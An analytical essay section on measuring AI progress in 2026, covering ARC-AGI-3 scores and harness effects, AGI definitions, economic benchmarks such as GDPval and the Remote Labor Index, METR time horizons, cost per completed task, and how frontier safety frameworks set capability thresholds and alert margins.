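In *momom2's shortform*, the forum user momom2 called the comparison of 100% for people with under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the makers had picked their measure to get a striking result. The foundation keeps only games that some people finish, takes the baseline from those people, steeply penalises anything slower and gives little credit for anything faster. In practice, momom2 argued, this is close to a pass-or-fail test. Much of this criticism is fair, and these choices probably made the gap between people and AI look wider in March than it was.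 But they also make a high AI score more impressive, because a system that gets close to 100% has finished games that most human testers did not.

### The scores of 2026

At the launch in March, the best model scored about 0.5%. By November three companies had models above 97%.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | With the maker's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
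| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 97.7% score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not name the harness, but the lower Standard score suggests that Anthropic's memory features were on. *Results* also lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1%. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a special setup to score 100%. The Standard scores for November are from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026). Anthropic's model is ahead in the Standard harness and OpenAI's is ahead with memory features, so the answer to which model learns better depends on the harness.

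ARC-AGI-3 still separates models widely outside the leading group. In November, Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2 Astra was only two points ahead of it on ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-3 evidently measures something the older puzzles no longer do. The gap could reflect the ability to explore, or it could come from the practice on older puzzles that the foundation suspects.

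### Why the harness mattered so much

A game can take hundreds of moves. In the Standard harness, a model loses its thinking after every move, so it has to rely on its notes. Astra handled this better than earlier models because it kept excellent notes, using its own shorthand for positions, rules and unfinished plans. The Provider Adapter, the harness that produced the 99.9%, lets the model keep its thinking.

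OpenAI had been complaining about this since July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of the game cd82 with its reasoning saved, when no leading model on that game's leaderboard had got past the first. Sol scored 38.3% overall. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this with Sol's official 7.8% and Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. However, the "tripled" in OpenAI's title fits the 13.3% that Sol had scored on the public games, so the claim to have beaten Opus 5 probably compared results on different sets of games.

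Chollet replied that testers may not use a harness built for the benchmark, but may use general settings available to every customer if they report them. This rule allows the adapter but excludes the harness described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which was built to make models "play like physicists". The harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 95.35%, partly because the researchers reran games with low scores using more reasoning effort and kept the better result. The model clearly had more ability than its official score indicated, but it relied on a method that people had supplied.

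Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort help to explain what went wrong in the Standard harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, extra reasoning effort hardly matters. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The most likely explanation is that Astra could usually work out the rules, but lost most of its points in the Standard harness because it didn't retain what it had worked out. Small differences in the table mean little, because the foundation runs each test only once.

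ARC Prize reports both results to show how models compare on equal terms and how well each does with its maker's own memory features. The foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember their earlier moves, but it can mislead in comparisons with earlier models. The 99.9% circulated widely next to Sol's 7.8%, and The Next Web, which had printed that comparison, later wrote that the like-for-like figures were 62.7% and 7.8%.

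People were still much more cost-efficient. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus the $5 bonus if they finished.

### What the makers concluded

ARC Prize called Astra's result a step change. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. This surprised the foundation, which had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people even after it could finish the games.

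In a different harness that let it run code, Astra built its own tools as it went along. For a maze game, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added the rules for fighting guards, and finally a model of how patrols moved. This behavior is hard to explain as recitation alone.

The foundation still found no proof of AGI, and Mike Knoop, its other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". That conclusion is sound. Astra showed that it can learn one kind of new thing about as efficiently as people, but ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers every skill a person can acquire. The foundation's games are small and have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of life.

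### Profiles and levels

Hendrycks and colleagues try to cover the whole range of abilities instead of looking for one revealing test. Their profiles score each ability out of ten and show where GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
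| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In the profile, Hendrycks and colleagues count the ARC-AGI puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-5 already had seven of the ten points there, so a later model with a perfect ARC-AGI score could gain at most three more. Memory storage is scored separately, and to do well on it the model would have to answer questions such as what the main conflict was in a film the user showed it last weekend.

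Hendrycks and colleagues provide a list of tasks with examples, not a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system against it with the best tests available at the time, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but two graders may reach different totals. In August 2026, their project page still gave GPT-5's 57% as the latest score, so the best-known attempt to put a number on AGI included no scores for that year's models.

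Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, welcomed the framework as a big improvement on single benchmarks but objected that equal weights understate how much a lack of memory storage matters. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weights would be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises them for saying exactly which human they compare the machine with, but notes that they never say whether a system only has to perform well when prompted. An employer would want to know whether it can also see what needs doing without being asked.

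*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposes a series of grades instead of a single threshold. It ranks systems by the share of skilled adults they match or beat. An Emerging system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, a Competent one is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an Expert one reaches the 90th percentile, a Virtuoso one reaches the 99th, and a Superhuman one outperforms everyone. The paper grades narrow and general systems separately, so a superb chess program gets no credit for generality. It rates the ChatGPT of 2023 as Emerging AGI.

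This makes it easier to talk about partial progress, but Morris and colleagues did not supply a set of tests, and a grade depends heavily on which tasks the grader picks. Google DeepMind began to fill that gap in 2026 by publishing a taxonomy of ten cognitive domains alongside a $200,000 hackathon on evaluation, according to the newsletter *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026). Both this scheme and the one by Hendrycks and colleagues assume that categories drawn from the human mind sensibly divide a machine's abilities. Statistical studies of benchmark scores can partly check that assumption.

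### Film plots, general relativity and ordinary people

In December 2024, Marcus, who also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. They agreed on ten tasks and bet on whether AI would manage at least eight of them by the end of 2027. One task is to follow a new film and know when to laugh. Another is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, which is close to what ARC-AGI-3 tests, although most video games are far messier than its puzzles. Others include writing long, bug-free programs from a layperson's description and turning mathematicians' written proofs into a form a computer can check.

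Three of the ten tasks call for Pulitzer-worthy books, Oscar-worthy screenplays and Nobel-worthy discoveries. A system that did the other seven would still have to succeed at one of these to reach the required eight. Almost no human could pass. A standard that high is fine for a bet about how far AI will get, but it makes the list a poor test of AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it.

Hassabis has suggested the even harder test of training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Like ARC Prize's hidden games, this would prevent the system from recalling the answer. The test would be hard to run, because there is much less text from before 1911 than current models train on, and a stray modern textbook could spoil the experiment. Success would be astonishing, but failure would be weak evidence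 against human-level intelligence, because nearly every physicist of 1911 would have failed too.

Legg sets a much lower bar with "Minimal AGI", his term for an agent with typical human abilities. He reserves "full AGI" for one that can also match the feats of exceptional people. A system could be a Minimal AGI and still fail Hassabis's test, which most people would also fail.

### Does the goal keep moving?

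The main objection to this approach is that its supporters move the goal whenever AI beats a test. ARC-AGI-1 went unbeaten for about five years. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on it in July 2026. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 less than six months after the test's release. The foundation followed each of the first two tests with a harder one, has started work on what should come after the third, and still says that AGI hasn't arrived. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar complaint about the term AGI, which they call "a constantly moving goalpost".

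ARC Prize replies that it built each test to expose one remaining gap between people and AI. ARC-AGI-1 tested whether a system could infer a rule from a few examples, ARC-AGI-2 whether it could combine several rules, and ARC-AGI-3 whether it could explore without being told the aim. On this account, it is fair to set a new test after systems pass an earlier one, because the new test measures a different ability. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before ARC-AGI-3 came out, already described the purpose as identifying what AGI still requires. The foundation also says it made clear at the launch that a top score would not prove AGI.

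The reply's logic is convincing, because an ability can be necessary for general intelligence without being sufficient. But the foundation has not always been so careful. When it published its human results, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." If a score below 1% is strong evidence that AGI is absent, a score near 100% must be at least some evidence that it is present. That evidence doesn't have to be conclusive, but anyone whose confidence didn't change after Astra's result wasn't using the test as evidence.

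A series of tests like this also needs a criterion for ending. Chollet offered one in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model did well on ARC-AGI-1. He wrote that AGI will be here when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This criterion is fixed, and the foundation could find that AI had met it.

ARC Prize's next benchmark will show whether the foundation still measures AI against ordinary people. The foundation is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement. Most of the people who came to its test centre in San Francisco could not improve an AI system or invent anything important in 90 minutes. If the new test has no baseline from people like them, the foundation will have switched its standard from the ordinary person to the inventor, and its critics will be right. It will have found another real gap between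 people and AI if ordinary volunteers can pass the test and the best models of the day cannot.

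## The case for testing AI on paid work

An accountant wondering whether to retrain wants to know which parts of accountancy an AI system can do, how often it gets them wrong and what it costs. Her employer and her government need the same facts, whatever AGI turns out to mean. They can learn little of this from a result showing that the system learns puzzle games as efficiently as human volunteers. Supporters of economic benchmarks, which consist of paid professional work or close imitations of it, want researchers to collect these facts directly.

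Nadella's growth test and Mensch's interest in reliable agents come from the same concern. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI directly on paid work because growth figures arrive late.

### GDPval

GDPval, OpenAI's economic benchmark, covers 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year. OpenAI's researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, they chose the mainly digital occupations that earn the most in total wages. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted for factors such as importance and frequency, were digital.

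People from those occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product the expert made in response. The files include spreadsheets, slide decks, engineering drawings and customer-support conversations. The average task takes an expert about seven hours, and a few take weeks.

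OpenAI used 220 of the tasks to compare AI with people. Another expert in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more pieces of work without being told who or what had made them. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the AI's work won or tied. A model that wins 30 out of 100 comparisons and ties 18 scores 48%, the same as a model that wins 48 and ties none, even though the second model's work is better than the human's more often.

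In October 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a result in which a competitor came first. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that OpenAI's own models had improved at a roughly steady rate, so the best models of late 2026 would presumably score much higher.

Later GDPval results are often given as a rating instead of a percentage. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), a study of whether economic benchmarks measure anything distinct from general ability, uses a July 2026 leaderboard from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that reports GDPval as an Elo rating. In this system, which comes from chess, a model rated 400 points above another has odds of 10 to 1 of winning a comparison, and one rated 100 points above has about a 64% chance. The ratings show which of two models does better work, but not whether either is as good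 as a professional, unless a professional is rated on the same scale.

OpenAI did not give a GDPval result when it launched GPT-6 Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) called the omission odd because OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. It reported no explanation. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still found no result on October 28. The reason may simply be expense. The original study used 1,980 comparisons per model, nine for each of 220 tasks, and each comparison took an expert more than an hour. OpenAI may instead have had a disappointing score or decided that the test had become too easy. The launch table included AutomationBench, another test of professional work, but Brockman declared the AGI era without a result from the test that OpenAI had built to cover the broadest range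 of paid work.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) sets a harsher test. One of its senior authors, Dan Hendrycks, is also the lead author of *A Definition of AGI*, which tries to measure general ability. The team recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work. After adding a few projects from elsewhere and discarding unsuitable ones, they had 240, including video games, product designs, architecture and data analysis. The average project had taken a professional 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half had taken 11.5 hours or less.

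An AI agent gets the client's brief and the input files. Trained evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that a design could satisfy the checklist and still fall below professional standards.

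The best agent in October 2025 passed 2.5% of the projects, or about six.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks that experts wrote from their own jobs | Mostly completed freelance projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Question for the judge | Is the AI's work as good as the expert's, or better? | Would a reasonable client accept it instead of the freelancer's? |
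| Best score, October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

A single model could plausibly get both scores. Suppose a long project consists of four pieces, each the size of a GDPval task, and the client rejects it if any piece falls short. A model that succeeds on each piece 47.6% of the time would complete 0.476⁴, or about 5%, of such projects. That is close to the actual result, but the same reasoning gives about 30% for a project of 11.5 hours, so length alone can't explain the gap between the scores.

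Much of the remaining difference between the two benchmarks' results probably comes from the kind of work they test. Mazeika and colleagues say GDPval's tasks are common to many professions, such as writing, web search and administration. The Remote Labor Index, their own benchmark, includes a lot of design, audio and video projects, which agents in 2025 handled badly. They interpret GDPval as evidence that AI can help people with their work, and the Remote Labor Index as a measure of whether it can complete a project alone. The GDPval score is more useful to an employer whose staff can correct the AI's drafts, and the Remote Labor Index score to a client who wants to send off a brief and get back a finished animation.

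The Remote Labor Index also measures autoflation, the percentage by which the total cost of all the projects falls if the client uses the cheapest method that works for each one. If freelancers charge $200, $600 and $1,200 for three projects, and an AI can do only the $200 one, for $20, the automation rate is 33%. But the client's bill falls from $2,000 to $1,820, so autoflation is only 9%. An AI with a high automation rate can therefore save clients little money if it completes mainly low-priced projects.

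### Whose work to test

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis argue that GDPval covers the wrong occupations. They think it is a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields that profit most from very capable models. Their benchmark covers chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading, among other fields, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% when they released it in early November 2026.

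That choice suits an investor or an AI company, but a government that wants to know what will happen to insurance clerks would learn nothing from GDPx. The 12% means that 2026's best models still fail most of a set of very demanding tasks, not that they can do only 12% of paid work.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, summarises a model's ability as a length of time. It asks people with relevant skills to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent. Models nearly always do better on tasks that take people less time, so METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

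$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

where *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2, so the horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5 is a good example because METR published its horizon at two levels of reliability. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quoted them as 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. Requiring 80% success shortens the horizon by a factor of about 5.5. The two figures imply that *k* is about 0.81, which determines the rest of the curve.

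| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5's implied chance of success |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

For 99% success, the curve gives a horizon of about 29 seconds, though this figure shouldn't be taken literally. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve, and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 29-second figure still shows why a buyer should ask which success rate a published horizon refers to.

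A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, not how long the model works. It also doesn't apply to all kinds of work. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share METR's chart often suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR's measurements are mostly of software tasks and can't support that conclusion alone.

### Longer horizons, harder measurement

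METR originally found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that horizons were now doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model of March 2025. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. If the ratio between horizons at 50% and 80% success is the same as it was for GPT-5, 27 hours at 50% would be about 5 hours at 80%.

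The full title of METR's update adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", partly because the old tasks have become too easy for the models. In a February progress report, METR (2026) said that most of the tasks behind its original calculation had taken people eight hours or less. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described the effect on the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally.

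Longer tasks help, but someone has to time people doing them. If two people each attempt 50 tasks that take 27 hours, the work takes 2,700 hours of skilled labour, even if every attempt succeeds. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and had to estimate the rest. METR also has limited capacity and warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some releases, so a buyer can't count on finding a figure for the newest model.

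*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how uncertainty about the time humans take to complete tasks affects METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. METR's evidence that AI is improving quickly is therefore much stronger than its evidence that a model's horizon is 27 hours rather than, say, 15.

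### The cost of a completed task

Brockman argued at Astra's launch that pricing by the token no longer makes sense. "What you actually want… is the price per task," he said, according to TechRepublic. Price per task is a better measure for customers than Huang's profitable tokens, which include tokens from failed attempts.

Consider a cheap model that charges $0.50 an attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, and an expensive one that charges $4 and succeeds 90% of the time. If an attempt costs *c*, checking the result costs *r* and the chance of success is *p*, the customer needs 1/*p* attempts on average. The expected cost of a completed task is then

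$$C=\frac{c+r}{p}$$

Suppose checking takes 15 minutes of an employee's time at $40 an hour, and the employee could do the whole task for $100.

| Cost of a completed task | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Retry until it works, free checking | $1.25 | $4.44 |
| Retry until it works, $10 per check | $26.25 | $15.56 |
| Try once, check, and have the employee redo failures | $70.50 | $24.00 |

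The cheap model is the better buy only if checking costs less than $2.30 per attempt. Checking might cost that little for software with good automatic tests, but it is unlikely to for a legal memo or a financial plan, since GDPval's expert graders spent more than an hour on each comparison. The figures in the table also hold only if the checker catches every mistake, and a mistake that reaches a client could cost far more than either model.

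Retrying a failed task helps only if the next attempt might succeed. A model that scores 40% might have a 40% chance of completing any given task, or it might always complete the same 40% of tasks and always fail the others. In the second case, a customer who paid for retries would gain nothing. A single score doesn't show the customer which case applies. In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, Roig (2025) ran a set of office-style tasks eight times on most of the models tested to measure how much results vary. Roig's employer, Kamiwaza, sells AI to businesses and so has an interest in the subject.

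Token prices can be a misleading guide to what a task costs. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On coding tasks at maximum effort, however, Astra used only a third as many tokens, so it cost about the same as Sol and scored slightly higher. OpenAI itself claims a saving of about 57% per completed software task, so the size of the advantage evidently depends on the tasks and settings. On Artificial Analysis' broader index, Astra scored no higher than Sol and cost more, because it didn't save enough tokens to offset their higher price.

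Costs also change quickly. By November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched the original Astra's score on that index at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A company that rejected Astra as too expensive in September would have had to recalculate ten weeks later. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, still isn't worth its price for many tasks.

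### Are the tasks too neat?

A GDPval request contains all the context the worker needs. In an office, people often have to find out what the client wants and which of several spreadsheets is current. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and found that performance dropped when they left out some context. The Remote Labor Index also excludes projects that require talking to anyone.

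Data from OpenAI and Google suggest a large gap between AI's benchmark results and its performance at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons with figures the two companies have released about their own staff's use of AI. Extrapolating from benchmark scores, Naam estimates that the best models of September 2026 should have had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

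Naam's comparison probably exaggerates the gap. METR's November figure of 27 hours is for 50% success, and if it shrinks to about 5 hours at 80%, the gap with OpenAI's figure is about 25-fold. Some of the employees' requests may also be impossible. If a quarter of the requests are, no model could score above 75% on the full set. But a 25-fold gap is still very large. OpenAI itself said in November that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

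Supporters of economic benchmarks can reply that the remedy is to test messier work, and several organisations have started to. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) added AA-Briefcase to its index. It is a private test of multi-week projects with many linked tasks and thousands of source files. METR has added tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although models had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5.

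The research group Epoch AI tested AI models on its own employees' work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard the group sets for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capabilities. One research group's work is a small sample, but these results support the objection that neat tasks make AI look more capable than it is. They also show that researchers can test for this problem, at least if they are willing to pay people to read and judge the results.

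### Do judges reward polish?

Expert graders may prefer a good-looking report to a correct one. This is a possible concern with GDPval, because the overall winner, Claude Opus 4.1, stood out for formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its work, including the layout, and let it choose the best of several attempts, its win rate rose by about five percentage points. The blinding was also imperfect, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

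Appearance is part of the job in many occupations, though, and a consultant would be criticized for handing in garbled slides. The graders also had to explain their choices, and their most common reason for preferring the human's work was that the AI hadn't fully followed the instructions. Their verdicts were still partly a matter of taste, since two human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Small differences between models on GDPval therefore mean little.

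Evaluators applying the client test in the Remote Labor Index agreed more than 94% of the time. This makes the test look more objective, but it is weak evidence that they were good judges, because nearly every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. High agreement will be stronger evidence once AI agents pass a substantial share of projects. AA-Briefcase takes a more promising approach by grading correctness, quality of analysis and presentation separately, so a buyer who cares only about correct answers could ignore the marks for presentation.

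### A job is more than its tasks

Even a perfect score on GDPval would not show that AI could replace the people in its 44 occupations. The benchmark leaves out physical work, conversations with colleagues, proprietary software and knowledge that nobody has written down. Suppose 60% of an occupation's work is digital, the minimum for inclusion, and an AI matches an expert on half of that digital work. It could take over at most 30% of the job, and somebody would still have to assign and check the work.

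Huang makes the same point about radiologists, who do more than read scans. The objection is weaker for freelancers. A client who orders a logo or an animation buys the finished product, so an AI that reliably delivers one can take the whole order. The Remote Labor Index therefore comes closer than GDPval to measuring a threat to people's income, although it leaves out dealing with clients, a part of freelancing that many people find difficult.

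An accountant can use economic benchmarks to see which of her tasks a machine already does well and cheaply, which is useful if she is choosing what to learn next. She can't use them to predict whether she will still have a job in five years. Finding out whether firms like hers respond by cutting staff or by taking on more clients requires field experiments and national statistics.

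## The case that safety planning needs capability thresholds

An AI developer can't wait for statistics on biological attacks before deciding how to stop its models from helping with one. Many people who work on AI safety therefore want developers to commit to capability thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that links such thresholds to tests and safeguards.

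### Why decide in advance?

Some abilities are dangerous before they are profitable. Revenue depends on how millions of customers use a model, but a single customer could cause a disaster. The ability to guide an amateur through making a pathogen would bring in almost no revenue. A model that automates AI research might also bring in nothing at first, because its developer could keep it in-house to build better models. Not every dangerous ability comes before profit. AI coding tools were selling well before OpenAI judged that any of its models had reached its highest threshold for hacking, which draws on similar skills. But a safety plan that relied on sales figures would miss dangerous abilities that hardly anyone pays for.

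Safeguards also take time to build. The policy history on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026) includes October 2024 plans for a set of filters, access controls and security measures called ASL-3, which the company switched on seven months later. OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), and a company needs chips to cover it.

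If a model becomes dangerous when it gains an ability, and safeguards take months to put in place, the developer has to decide in advance which evidence will trigger which action. It can also think more clearly then, because once the model is finished, the developer is under pressure from a launch date and competitors. OpenAI says it published its first framework in December 2023, well before its models approached these levels, so that it would have a plan when they did.

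Revenue and growth figures arrive too late to serve as that evidence, and evidence about ability can be late too. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a November 2026 securities filing that much of its evidence on the pace of its own research comes from "lagging indicators". A trend in model capabilities speeds up only after the research that caused it. Anthropic's policy accounts for this delay by letting the company act on progress it expects as well as progress it has observed.

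### From threat to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a threshold for biological weapons that shows how the process works.

1. The developer describes how a model could lead to severe harm. In this case, someone with basic technical training wants to make a known pathogen but has no expert to ask.
2. It names the ability that would make the difference. OpenAI's "High" threshold is help that goes meaningfully beyond what such a person could get from the tools of 2021.
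3. It tests for that ability, for instance by asking the model to work out why a laboratory procedure failed.
4. It sets an alarm below the dangerous level. Google DeepMind calls this an alert threshold, and designs it to go off before a model can reach the dangerous level between two assessments.
5. Someone decides what the evidence means. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation that the company's leaders can accept or reject.
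6. The developer applies the safeguards. OpenAI requires protection against theft while it develops such a model, and protection against misuse before it releases one.

A benchmark score is one piece of evidence in the third step. OpenAI could replace every benchmark it uses without changing the threshold.

OpenAI also has rules for deciding which abilities get a threshold. The ability must have a plausible path to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must be new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI must also be able to measure the ability. The measurement rule alone would probably exclude AGI, since nobody agrees on a test for it.

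### How early the alarm has to go off

Suppose an ability becomes dangerous at level *D* and doubles every *d* months. The developer tests for it every *T* months and needs *L* months to build the safeguards. In the worst case, a model is just below the alarm level on the day of a test. Nobody looks again for *T* months, and the safeguards then take another *L* months. To be ready in time, the developer must set the alarm at or below

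$$A=\frac{D}{2^{(T+L)/d}}$$

METR's time horizons make a convenient example, although none of the three companies uses them to define a threshold. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, in six months. If a model became dangerous when it could do tasks that take people 100 hours, the warning threshold would have to be set at the levels in this table.

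| Time between tests | Time to build safeguards | Alarm if horizons double every 7 months | Alarm if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None, already built | 55 hours | 31 hours |
| 6 months | 6 months | 30 hours | 10 hours |
| 3 months | 6 months | 41 hours | 18 hours |
| 1 month | 6 months | 50 hours | 26 hours |

The 100-hour figure is invented, but the tenfold margin in the second row follows from METR's doubling time. A developer in that position should already have started work, because the best public models reached up to 27 hours in November. Measurement error calls for a wider margin. An earlier check of METR's data suggests that the true horizon could be 2.3 times the measured one, in which case the 10-hour alarm should be set at a little over 4 hours.

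Faster progress requires a much larger margin. If the doubling time halved again, to 1.8 months, the tenfold margin would become a hundredfold one, and the alarm would have to go off at one hour. Nearly every model would set it off, so the developer might as well build the safeguards right away. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to AP (2026). That doesn't mean the doubling time of any particular ability has halved, but last year's margins may well be too small.

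Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required tests every three months and a sixfold safety buffer, measured by the effective computing power behind a model. A year later, the company lengthened the interval to six months because frequent testing left its teams too little time to improve the tests. It also dropped the fixed buffer because it thought the science wasn't good enough to determine how large a buffer should be. Both reasons are sensible, but the table shows the drawback of a longer interval when progress speeds up.

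The timing of the developers' assessments can also depend on AI progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a general risk report every three to six months and a separate analysis whenever the company releases a significantly more capable model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says the company may test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress makes its safety buffer inadequate.

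### One ability in three frameworks

All three frameworks cover the automation of AI research. Anthropic explains that this ability matters so much because every other dangerous ability could arrive sooner if AI speeds up AI research.

| | What counts as crossing the threshold | What the company says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development, assess its models' alignment, and publish the findings with outside review |
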